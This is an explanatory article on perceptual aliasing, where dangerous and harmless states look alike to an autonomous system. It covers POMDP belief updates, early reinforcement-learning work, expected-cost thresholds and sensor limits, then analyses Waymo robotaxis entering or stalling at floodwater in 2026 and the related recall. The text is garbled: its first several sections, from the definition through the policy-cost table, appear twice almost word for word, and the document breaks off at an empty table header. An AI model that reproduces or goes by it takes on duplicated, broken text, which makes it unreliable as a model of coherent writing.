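# Look-alike states: when dangerous and harmless situations appear the same to an autonomous system

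## What perceptual aliasing is and when it is dangerous

Perceptual aliasing occurs when two or more states of the world look the same, or nearly the same, to an autonomous system but call for different actions. Researchers named the problem in the early 1990s while studying programs that learn by trial and error. It can affect any machine that acts on limited sensors. A robot may confuse two identical corridors. A driverless car that comes to water on the road, as a robotaxi did in San Antonio in 2026, has to tell a puddle from a flood. The puddle and the flood are a look-alike pair, meaning a harmless state and a dangerous state that the system has trouble telling apart.

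### State, observation, action and belief

Suppose a car comes round a bend at night and there is water across the road. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the depth of the water and the speed of the car. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver. A camera records a dark, shiny surface. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves, which give a coarser picture but also directly measure how fast an object is approaching. The *actions* available to the car are driving on, stopping and turning round. The *belief* is the probability that the car's software assigns to each possible state, given everything it has observed so far, for example 99% shallow and 1% deep.

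The usual mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out, the model has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. It also has probabilities for how each action changes the state, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for each observation in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The controller never receives the state itself. It keeps a belief, and after taking action a and receiving observation o it updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

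new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s), summed over all states s

The sum predicts where the action has probably led. The first factor then raises the probability of states that would make the new observation likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If it tries once and doesn't reach the goal, its belief becomes 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After a second try that doesn't reach the goal, the figures are 10%, 16.4% and 73.6%. The three squares still look identical, but the robot now has a fair idea of where it is from its history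 alone.

### Where the term comes from

Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named the problem perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Their simulated robot moved coloured blocks but could attend to only two objects at a time. Its whole description of the scene was 20 bits long, and two different piles of blocks could produce the same 20 bits.

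Whitehead and Ballard showed the damage on a toy problem with eight states in a line and a reward of 5,000 at the far end, where moving right is always correct. Because the reward is discounted for distance, the third state is worth 2,048 and the sixth 4,000. They gave the learner a description that merged these two states. Its estimate for the merged state fell between the two true values, so the third state looked better than it was, and a learner just past it began to turn back. Even a learner that started with the best policy drifted away from it and then oscillated without settling.

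Moving right was correct in both merged states, so aliasing can ruin learning even when the right action is the same in each state. The 1991 definition, which covers any overlap between world states and internal descriptions, is broader than the one that matters for safety. Whitehead and Ballard wrote that such overlap could be "a blessing or a curse". It helps when a description groups situations that have the same right action and the same value, because this makes a huge problem small.

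Their remedy, the "lion" algorithm, had the robot look at the scene in several ways before each move. It then reset to zero the value of any description that had predicted more reward than the robot received. The algorithm works only in a deterministic world where every state has at least one reliable description.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) defines perceptual aliasing as occurring only when the states that look alike require different actions. Chrisman's example is a robot that can see only forward, when the right move depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. The robot therefore has to keep track of things out of view. Chrisman's program learned a probabilistic model to do this, which meant discovering which distinctions in the world were worth keeping. It worked in a simple simulation, though slowly. Two years later, McCallum's *Instance-Based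 State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* compared it with a method that stores the raw sequence of actions, observations and rewards. To choose an action, McCallum's program finds the past moments whose recent history best matches the present and averages what followed. On Chrisman's test, a spaceship-docking task in which some sensors were wrong 30% of the time, Chrisman's method took almost 8,000 steps to learn and McCallum's took fewer than 1,000, although the policy McCallum's method learned was not quite the best possible.

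Some researchers had proposed tolerating aliased states, either by accepting the wrong action in some of them or by choosing at random in proportion to how common each state was. In an early remark about safety, McCallum objected that either approach may be too dangerous where a wrong action can do harm.

### Exact and probabilistic aliasing

Pathak, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space Planning*, give two definitions. Write h(x, A) for the noise-free observation of scene A from viewpoint x. Two scenes A and B show *exact* aliasing if there are viewpoints x and x′ for which

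h(x, A) = h(x′, B).

Real readings are noisy, so the same scene can give different readings on different occasions. *Probabilistic* aliasing means that a reading z has nearly the same probability under both scenes, to within a small threshold ε:

|P(z | A, x) − P(z | B, x′)| < ε.

When several places look the same to a robot, its probability estimate of where it is has a separate peak for each place it might be. Averaging the peaks would give a location where the robot almost certainly is not.

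*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) illustrates the two causes with two-state examples. In one, the sensor always gives the same reading, so it provides no information about the state. In the other, the sensor is right 80% of the time in either state, so each reading is evidence of the state but could be wrong.

The probabilistic definition has a weakness for safety because it uses the difference between two probabilities, while the effect of an observation on a belief depends on their ratio. A particular camera image might have probability 0.0010 in shallow water and 0.0001 in deep water. The difference, 0.0009, would fall below most thresholds, yet the image is ten times as likely in shallow water. Whether a factor of ten is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

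### Unequal costs

Aliasing is often harmless. Water 3 cm deep and water 5 cm deep may look identical, but an ordinary car can drive through either. Aliasing becomes a safety problem when the look-alike states require different actions and one of the two possible errors does far more harm than the other.

Say that driving into deep water costs 1,000, stopping for shallow water costs 1, and the two correct choices cost nothing. (The figures are invented, and only their ratio matters.) If p is the belief that the water is deep, driving on costs 1,000p on average and stopping costs 1 − p. Driving on is the better choice only if

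1,000p < 1 − p, that is, p / (1 − p) < 1/1,000.

The odds of deep water have to be below 1 to 1,000.

Now suppose that 1% of the water the car meets is deep, so the odds of deep water are 1 to 99 before any reading. A reading multiplies those odds by its probability under deep water divided by its probability under shallow. For the odds to fall below 1/1,000, the reading must be more than 1,000/99, or about ten, times as likely under shallow water as under deep. During a storm, 30% of the water might be deep, and the reading would then have to be about 430 times as likely under shallow water. The same image can therefore justify driving on in dry weather but stopping during a storm.

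A car that simply acted on the likeliest state would get this wrong. With no useful reading, "shallow" is 99% likely, and driving on has an expected cost of 10, against 0.99 for stopping. Kaelbling and colleagues considered using the most probable state as the belief and rejected it as insufficient in general, because a system also has to take its own uncertainty into account. Several simple policies compare as follows when 1% of the water is deep and each sensor is equally accurate in both states:

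| Policy | Average cost per encounter |
|---|---|
| Always drive on | 10.00 |
| Drive on when an 80%-accurate sensor reads "shallow" | 2.20 |
| Always stop | 0.99 |
| Drive on when a 99%-accurate sensor reads "shallow" | 0.11 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 |

Following the 80% sensor leads to more than twice the expected loss of ignoring it and stopping every time. The sensor is only four times as likely to read "shallow" in shallow water as in deep water, and driving on requires a factor of ten. A sensor with the same accuracy in shallow and deep water would need to be right about 91% of the time for a single reading to justify driving on. Two 80% readings of "shallow" would give a factor of 16, which is enough if their errors are independent. Two consecutive frames of the same dark surface will tend to share their errors, so I would not count them as two readings.

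## What perceptual aliasing is and when it is dangerous

Perceptual aliasing occurs when two or more states of the world look the same, or nearly the same, to an autonomous system but require different actions. Researchers named the problem in the early 1990s while studying programs that learn by trial and error. It can affect any machine that acts on limited sensors. A robot may confuse two identical corridors. A driverless car that comes to water on the road, as a robotaxi did in San Antonio in 2026, has to tell a puddle from a flood. The puddle and the flood are a look-alike pair, meaning a harmless state and a dangerous state that the system has trouble telling apart.

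### State, observation, action and belief

Suppose a car comes round a bend at night and there is water across the road. The *state* is whatever is true of the world and matters for what happens next, such as the depth of the water and the speed of the car. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver. A camera records a dark, shiny surface. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves, which give a coarser picture but directly measure how fast an object is approaching. The *actions* available to the car are driving on, stopping and turning round. The *belief* is the set of probabilities the car's software assigns to the possible states, given everything it has observed, for example 99% shallow and 1% deep.

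The usual mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out, the model has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. It also has probabilities for how each action changes the state, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for each observation in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The controller never receives the state itself. It keeps a belief, and after taking action a and receiving observation o it updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

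new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s), summed over all states s

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The first factor then raises the probability of states that would make the new observation likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. After one attempt that doesn't reach the goal, the probabilities are 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After a second such attempt, they are 10%, 16.4% and 73.6%. The three squares still look identical, but the robot now has a fair idea of where it is from its history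 alone.

### Where the term comes from

Whitehead and Ballard (1991) coined the term "perceptual aliasing" in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Their simulated robot moved coloured blocks but could attend to only two objects at a time. It described each scene in 20 bits, and two different piles of blocks could produce the same description.

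Whitehead and Ballard showed the damage on a toy problem. Eight states form a line with a reward of 5,000 at the far end, so moving right is always correct. Discounted for distance, the third state is worth 2,048 and the sixth 4,000. They gave the learner a description that merged these two states. Its estimate for the merged state fell between the two true values, so the third state looked better than it was, and a learner just past it began to turn back. Even a learner that started with the best policy drifted away from it and then kept oscillating.

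Moving right was correct in both of the merged states, so aliasing can wreck learning even when the right action is the same. The 1991 definition is broader than the one that matters for safety, because it covers any overlap between world states and internal descriptions. Whitehead and Ballard wrote that such overlap "can be a blessing or a curse". It is a blessing when a description groups situations that share the same right action and the same value, because this makes a huge problem small.

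Their remedy, the "lion" algorithm, had the robot look at the scene in several ways before each move. If a description had predicted more reward than the robot received, the algorithm reset that description's value to zero. This works only if the world is deterministic and every world state has at least one reliable description.

Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, defined aliasing as occurring only when the look-alike states require different actions. In Chrisman's example, a robot can see only forward, but the right move depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, so it has to keep track of things out of sight. Chrisman's program did this by learning a probabilistic model, which required discovering which distinctions in the world were worth keeping. It worked in a simple simulation, though it learned slowly. Two years later McCallum, in *Instance-Based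 State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with a program that stores the raw sequence of actions, observations and rewards. To choose an action, McCallum's program finds the past moments whose recent history best matches the present and averages what followed. On Chrisman's test, a spaceship-docking task in which some sensors were wrong 30% of the time, McCallum's program learned in fewer than 1,000 steps, compared with almost 8,000 for Chrisman's, although the resulting policy was not quite the best possible.

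Some researchers had proposed tolerating aliased states, either by accepting the wrong action in some of them or by choosing actions at random in proportion to how common each state was. In an early remark about safety, McCallum objected that either approach may be too dangerous where a wrong action can do harm.

### Exact and probabilistic aliasing

Pathak, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space Planning*, give two definitions. Write h(x, A) for the noise-free observation of scene A from viewpoint x. Two scenes A and B show *exact* aliasing if there are viewpoints x and x′ for which

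h(x, A) = h(x′, B).

Real readings are noisy, so the same scene can give different readings on different occasions. *Probabilistic* aliasing means that a reading z has nearly the same probability under both scenes, to within a small threshold ε:

|P(z | A, x) − P(z | B, x′)| < ε.

When different places look the same to a robot, its belief about its position can split into separate peaks, one for each place it might be. Averaging the peaks could give a position where the robot almost certainly is not.

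*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives a two-state example of each cause. In the first, the sensor always gives the same reading, so it reveals nothing about the state. In the second, the sensor is right 80% of the time in either state, so each reading is evidence of the state but doesn't prove it.

The probabilistic definition has a weakness for safety purposes because it uses the difference between probabilities, while their ratio determines how much an observation changes a belief. A camera image might have probability 0.0010 if the water is shallow and 0.0001 if it is deep. The difference of 0.0009 would fall below most thresholds, but the image is ten times as likely if the water is shallow. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how harmful each possible error would be.

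### Unequal costs

Many look-alike situations are harmless. Water 3 cm deep and water 5 cm deep may look identical, but an ordinary car can drive through either. The resemblance becomes a safety problem when the situations require different actions and one of the two possible errors is far more harmful than the other.

Say that driving into deep water costs 1,000, stopping for shallow water costs 1, and the two correct choices cost nothing. (The figures are invented, and only their ratio matters.) If p is the belief that the water is deep, driving on costs 1,000p on average and stopping costs 1 − p. Driving on is the better choice only if

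1,000p < 1 − p, that is, p / (1 − p) < 1/1,000.

The odds of deep water have to be below 1 to 1,000.

Suppose that 1% of the water the car meets is deep, so the odds of deep water are 1 to 99 before any reading. A reading multiplies those odds by its probability in deep water divided by its probability in shallow water. To bring the odds from 1/99 to below 1/1,000, the reading must be more than about ten times (1,000/99) as likely in shallow water as in deep water. During a storm, 30% of the water might be deep, and the reading would then have to be about 430 times as likely in shallow water. The car may therefore need to stop during a storm when it sees an image that would justify driving on in a dry week.

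A car that simply acted on the likeliest state would get this wrong. With no useful reading, "shallow" is 99% likely, and driving on has an expected cost of 10, against 0.99 for stopping. Kaelbling and colleagues considered using the most probable state as the belief and rejected it as insufficient in general, because a system also has to take its own uncertainty into account. Here is how some simple policies compare when 1% of the water is deep and each sensor is equally accurate in both states:

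| Policy | Average cost per encounter |
|---|---|
| Always drive on | 10.00 |
| Drive on when an 80%-accurate sensor reads "shallow" | 2.20 |
| Always stop | 0.99 |
| Drive on when a 99%-accurate sensor reads "shallow" | 0.11 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 |

Following the 80% sensor leads to more than twice the expected loss of ignoring it and stopping every time. The sensor is only four times as likely to read "shallow" over shallow water as over deep water, and driving on requires a ratio of ten. A sensor of this kind must be right about 91% of the time for a single reading to justify driving on. Two 80% readings that agree would give a ratio of 16, which is enough if their errors are independent. Consecutive frames of the same dark surface probably share most of their errors, so they should not count as two readings.

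Stopping does well in the table because it is tolerable in both states. Heng (2026) proves a general version of this in *Global Coherence*, a paper from the company Tote AI. A policy can guarantee a valid action exactly when, for every observation, all the states that could produce it share at least one valid action. If k look-alike states have no valid actions in common, even a randomized policy succeeds at most 1/k of the time in the worst case. On a quiet street with water across it, the look-alike states usually share a valid action. In a fast freeway lane they may not, since braking hard for an obstacle that is not there risks a collision from behind.

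### The lowest possible error

How well any software could tell two states apart from a given reading depends on a quantity called total variation distance. A yes-or-no fact about the reading, such as "the surface shows ripples", may hold more often in one state than in the other. The total variation distance is the largest such difference in probability over all possible facts. It is 0 if the two states give readings with identical probabilities, and 1 if they never give the same reading.

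For two equally likely states,

lowest possible error rate = (1 − total variation distance) / 2.

The best guess for each reading is the state that makes that reading more likely, and the guess is wrong whenever the other state is the true one. Over all readings, those errors add up to half the overlap between the two distributions, and the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) already calls this result folklore. Spaan's 80% sensor has a total variation distance of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a lowest error of 20%. The sensor that always gives the same reading has a distance of 0 and a lowest error of 50%, the same as guessing at random.

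An error rate counts both mistakes equally, so it is a poor guide to danger on its own. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives a version of the identity that weights each mistake by its cost and each state by its frequency. With the flood figures, the lowest average cost is 0.99 for both a useless sensor and the 80% sensor, the same as the cost of always stopping. One reading from the 80% sensor therefore doesn't improve this decision, even though the sensor cuts the error rate on equally likely states from 50% to 20%.

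The calculation requires knowing the probability of each reading in each state. Nobody knows these probabilities for camera images, and estimating the limit from data is a separate problem.

### Sensor, model or decision

Processing a reading can easily reduce the total variation distance between two states but can never increase it. Failures can therefore be sorted by where the difference between the states was lost.

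*Sensor-level aliasing* means that the raw readings do not distinguish the states, so no processing of those readings can. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) extended this kind of limit from guessing a state to carrying out a task. It measured how much task-relevant information a sensor provides and used this to derive an upper bound on the expected reward of any control policy, first for single decisions and then for sequences. One of its examples was obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor. The bound holds however good the software is, though a different sensor or a second viewpoint can raise it.

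More thinking does not help either. Heng gave a language model 40 tasks that each depended on one past event. The model solved all 40 when it could see the event, but only 12 to 17 when the event was hidden, and guessing would solve about 13. Longer reasoning, voting, and splitting the work into roles did not do significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

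In *model-level aliasing*, the raw readings differ, but the system's internal description of the scene omits the difference. Jodogne and Piater (2007), in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, built a program that deliberately starts this way, with every image in a single class. It then uses its rewards to find classes that mix images needing different reactions, adds the visual feature that best splits them, and repeats. In simulated navigation tasks, this removed the aliasing except when the available features were too few or too similar.

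The example also shows how training can cause the fault. A program that keeps only the features that affect its reward will drop the rest. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of their own actions, warns that a feature irrelevant to reward may still be relevant to safety. If every stretch of water in a car's training data was shallow, the training gave the software no reason to keep the cues that indicate depth.

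Forgetting is also a form of model-level aliasing, because a system's readings include its past ones. *IntentVLA* (2026) introduced a robot-arm benchmark built from moments that look almost identical but need different next moves. Of the five moments that looked most like a given one, about half belonged to a different intention, although recent frames still contained the information needed to tell them apart. Designers now commonly feed a system several recent observations at once, or give it a network with a running memory. But a system may still use this history poorly. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), models had to recognize handwritten digits from partial glimpses. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy fell from 99% on whole digits to 38% on glimpses, even with every earlier glimpse available. Some of that drop may have come from choosing poorly where to look next, so that the model never gathered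 the information it needed.

A *decision fault* is a wrong action by a system that had distinguished the dangerous state from the harmless one, or had enough evidence to be unsure which it was in. The car that correctly computes a 1% chance of deep water and drives on is a clear example, because its threshold for stopping was too high.

Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. The planning stage is at fault if it ignores an accurate warning, but if the warning never arose because the internal description had lost the hazard, the fault lies in that description, however badly the planner then behaved. They add that a collision alone does not show which stage failed first. Finding out requires the raw sensor data and a record of how the software interpreted it, and outsiders seldom have either. In the United States, safety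 recalls provide some of the missing information, because manufacturers must file a description of any safety defect with the federal regulator. They must also fix the defect free of charge, and for a driverless fleet the fix is often a software update.

### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate attacks

Aliasing is easy to confuse with unfamiliar input, where the system meets something unlike its training data, such as an overturned trailer or a road covered in foam. Engineers can look for unfamiliar inputs with a detector that measures how far a new input lies from the training data, but that detector may miss a look-alike state. A flooded dip can look like any wet road, and the more closely it resembles the thousands of harmless wet roads in the training data, the more confident the software is likely to be. The two problems overlap, since gaps in training data are one reason a model fails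 to distinguish dangerous states from harmless ones.

Aliasing is different from an attack, in which somebody deliberately alters the scene or the data to cause a mistake. An attacker can create a look-alike pair, for instance by altering a road sign, but aliasing also occurs without an attacker. Defences that search for signs of tampering don't help in those cases, because an image such as a photograph of real water contains none.

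Restricting where a system may drive has the same problem. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to operate. A company may exclude flooded roads from this domain, but the exclusion protects the car only if the car detects the flooding or receives a warning about it.

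## Robotaxis on flooded roads, April to November 2026

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running paid robotaxis in 11 US cities by May 2026, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. In April and May its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta. In November they stopped at floodwater in San Francisco and held up traffic. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its system handles successfully. Driving in rain mostly requires seeing through it and keeping a grip on the road, but once water has collected on the road, the car also has to judge whether it can cross.

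### San Antonio and recall 26E026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it days later. Nobody was hurt. About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another Waymo near McCullough Avenue in the same city (Electrek, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix*, 2026; Texas Public Radio, 2026).

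Waymo suspended its San Antonio service, and on 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. According to the filing, the defect is that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

On the day of the accident, Waymo applied an interim remedy to every affected car. It used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the system's operational design domain, excluding more of the times and places in which a car was likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. The filing describes no change to how a car detects water or how it responds to it.

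Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the remedy as not supplied and requires an amended report describing it. On 21 May Waymo was still working on further software updates for flooded roads. As of early December, it is unclear whether Waymo has filed the amended report. Waymo's earlier recall over school buses had gone faster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software update that Waymo had already installed in every affected car.

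### Atlanta, 20 May

A month after the San Antonio accident, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. According to TTNews, Waymo said the car had reached the water before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood alert. Waymo's own operational safeguards had not triggered either, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Have To Take A Break In Atlanta* (2026). Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one car needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions footage of a car standing in water almost up to its headlights.

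The most detailed account comes from Rachael Knudsen, an AJC videographer whose usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours by Waymo. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church parking lot. A customer-service agent reversed it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked to a halt, and stayed there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. Then it came to a road under a bridge where, Knudsen said, the right lane held more water and cars in the left lane were getting through more easily. The Waymo took the right lane and got stuck again. The Washington Times (2026) quotes her remark to a television station that the car seemed to slow less than she had expected before it hit one pool, which she said wasn't incredibly deep.

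If Knudsen is right, the recall describes the problem too narrowly. The defect in the filing is that cars detect water on faster roads and slow down but don't stop. Her car apparently entered water on a city street at normal speed. But a passenger can't tell what the software has detected, and this is one person's recollection of a stressful ride.

Waymo halted service in Atlanta and then, with more storms forecast, in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since April. Semafor put the total at six cities. Service resumed in Atlanta on 27 May, and Waymo said it had resumed in the other cities too, according to AJC (2026). Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return premature and argued that companies should have to show that their cars can drive safely in bad weather before they carry passengers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies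 automated driving, thought the pause was responsible but not a long-term solution, since people also need to travel in bad weather. He expected Waymo to need much more data on floods, probably including data from cars with human drivers.

### San Francisco, 18 November

In San Francisco the cars made the opposite error. Heavy rain flooded parts of the city on the morning of 18 November, and water spouted from manhole covers on Oak Street. At about 10:20 a Waymo stopped in front of the water, blocking one of the only passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Julia Daniel, who filmed it, complained that the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Across town, Edward Frazer had been riding in a Waymo for an hour and a half, and it had pulled over more than ten times. He could no longer reach the company's support line and guessed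 that too many other riders were calling.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several more cars caused jams. Waymo suspended service at around 11 a.m. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Some of the cars still in service got stuck despite these precautions.

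Service resumed the next day. Waymo paused it again from 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the weather arrived. Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) attributes the pause to expected rain and king tides, unusually high tides that can flood low-lying streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie announced the pause without giving an end date, and Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) described it as indefinite.

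### Perception or decision?

The case for a decision fault rests on Waymo's own wording. The San Antonio car detected a flooded lane that Waymo called "potentially untraversable", and it slowed down, so the detection reached the software that controls speed. But the car still drove on. With the previous section's invented figures, driving on was right only if the odds of deep water were below 1 to 1,000. Waymo's engineers would be very unlikely to call a lane potentially untraversable at those odds.

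The restriction to higher-speed roads also suggests a problem with the decision, since the speed limit doesn't affect how deep the water is. It does affect the danger of stopping, because a car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Suppose the harm from stopping there is 20 instead of 1, whatever the depth, and the harm from entering deep water is still 1,000. Driving on is then the better choice only when the chance of deep water is below 2%. A car that estimated the chance at 1% would be right to continue. On a day when 30% of flooded lanes are deep, the expected harm is 300 from driving on and 20 from stopping. There was reason to expect floods on 20 April, when two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area, both with a "considerable" threat tag, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. It isn't clear from the filing whether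 the car's software took the warnings into account.

The case for aliasing starts from the same phrase. The car detected water, but nothing in the filing suggests that the software could tell whether the water was too deep to cross. If it labeled both crossable and uncrossable lanes "potentially untraversable", the label could not help to tell them apart. Slowing down would then be an understandable compromise, because it is the right response to shallow water, and if nearly all the lanes with this label had turned out to be crossable, the engineers would have seen it work many times. The role of speed also fits this reading, because a car on a faster road has less time to look and must judge the water from farther away.

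Both the depth and the current were unknown. In its summary, NHTSA refers to "standing water", but water that sweeps a car into a creek is moving, and a current can carry off a car that could have crossed still water of the same depth.

The later events support the aliasing interpretation more than San Antonio does. In Atlanta a car reportedly chose the deeper of two lanes, and in San Francisco a car reportedly stopped rather than take the shallowest lane. A system that could judge depth would make only the first mistake if it were too willing to enter water, and only the second if it were too cautious. A system that can't judge depth will make both, and changing its threshold for stopping will reduce one mistake only by increasing the other. The comparison is rough because six months and an unknown number of software changes separate the two cars, and the San Francisco car may have stopped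 on Oak Street because of the spouting water or the traffic around it.

The evidence in the filing points to a decision fault in San Antonio, though there may have been other faults too. The car should have stopped because it couldn't determine the water's depth, and it didn't. But both diagnoses can be true, and fixing the decision alone would probably lead to more incidents like the one on Oak Street. Atlanta is harder to classify because nobody outside Waymo knows whether Knudsen's car detected the water before it drove in.

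Waymo was more explicit about causes in its freeway recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the cars' behaviour to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognize a construction zone.

### Which records would settle it

Waymo presumably has most of the evidence that outsiders lack. Four kinds of record would be the most useful:

- **The software's description of the scene, moment by moment.** It may have included an estimate of depth, or only a label for flooded lanes. An estimate of "deep", or of "unknown", would confirm the decision fault. A confident "shallow" would move the blame to perception.
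- **The raw camera, lidar and radar data from the approach.** Engineers could work out the true depth from a survey of the road and the height the water reached, then test whether any method can recover it from the recording. They would also need recordings of lanes that cars crossed safely, since aliasing is a relation between two situations and one recording can't establish it. If some method separates the deep lanes from the shallow ones, the car's software lost the difference (model-level aliasing). If every method fails, the likelier explanation is that the readings never contained it (sensor-level aliasing), although a better method might still turn up.
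- **The planner's options and their scores.** The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's movements. Its log might show that it considered stopping and rejected it, perhaps because of the risk from behind, or that it never considered stopping at all. Distance matters here as well. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, so a detection at 20 metres would have left it little choice except hard braking.
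- **Any exchange with remote assistance**, the people at a distance who answer a driverless car's questions or suggest what it should do. The filing doesn't mention any. If the car had asked and a person had told it to continue, the failure would be partly human.

Engineers could also replay the approach in simulation, changing only the stated probability of deep water and raising it in steps from zero until the planner stopped the car. They could then compare that threshold with the probability the car's software had assigned to deep water on 20 April. If the planner stopped only when the probability reached 60%, the fault is in its decision-making. If it would have stopped at 0.1% and the software had assigned a lower probability than that, the fault is in perception. The software might have no place to enter a probability of deep water, which would show that its internal description could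 not represent the difference that mattered.

Wang and colleagues assign fault to the earliest stage that failed, which could change the verdict. If the raw data contained the water's depth and the software dropped it, the fault would lie in perception.

### Why weather alerts are not enough

San Antonio was under flood warnings on the day of the accident that prompted the interim remedy. A rule keeping cars off flood-prone fast roads during such warnings could have kept the car away from the creek, if the warnings were issued before it got there. In Atlanta, the warning came too late for such a rule to help.

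Before an alert can move cars out of an area, gauges and weather radar must register the rain, a forecaster must issue a warning, and the company must change its restrictions. Meanwhile, water runs toward the lowest part of the road. In a hypothetical cloudburst, an underpass might become impassable after 15 minutes and the restriction might take effect after 25, leaving ten minutes in which cars could drive into the water. Waymo told AJC that official alerts are "just one of the inputs in our weather monitoring", but in Atlanta the other inputs did not make up for the delay. Leaving the road can also be dangerous, as when Knudsen's car pulled over into a flooded parking lot.

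Alerts also cover a much larger area than the hazard. A warning may apply to a large part of a city when only one lane under one bridge is dangerous. The company can withdraw the whole fleet because of a few flooded streets, or leave some cars running and hope that they can recognize deep water. In San Francisco, Waymo first reduced its fleet, then withdrew it completely later that morning. The pause on 23 November was easier to plan because tides are predictable far in advance and forecasters expected the heavy rain to come a day later.

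Weather forecasts cannot warn of a flood from a burst water main, which can happen on a dry day. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer. A car that has learned that deep water is usually rarer in dry weather might be more willing to drive through water on a dry day, so it could be badly overconfident when a main has just burst.

### Human drivers

People also underestimate the depth of floodwater and drive into it, as Electrek noted, though it hoped a human driver would have turned around in San Antonio. Barmann reported that on the morning of the Oak Street jam, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards.

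Examples like these don't give an error rate, because a count of rescues or drownings leaves out drivers who came to deep water and turned back, and those drivers have no reason to report it. Waymo didn't compare its cars with human drivers in its flood filing. The company could calculate part of its own error rate, because its logs should contain every flooded lane its cars detected, including those they didn't enter. Water the cars didn't detect would be missing from that count unless it was deep enough to stop them.

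## What sensors can tell about water on a road

A car that comes to a shiny patch of road has to work out whether it is water and, if so, how deep. Its sensors supply plenty of evidence about the presence of water but very little about its depth. Most of what they receive comes from the surface, which can look identical over 5 cm of water and over a metre. Typical daytime readings are as follows:

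| Sensor | Dry asphalt | Wet film | Puddle | Deep water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
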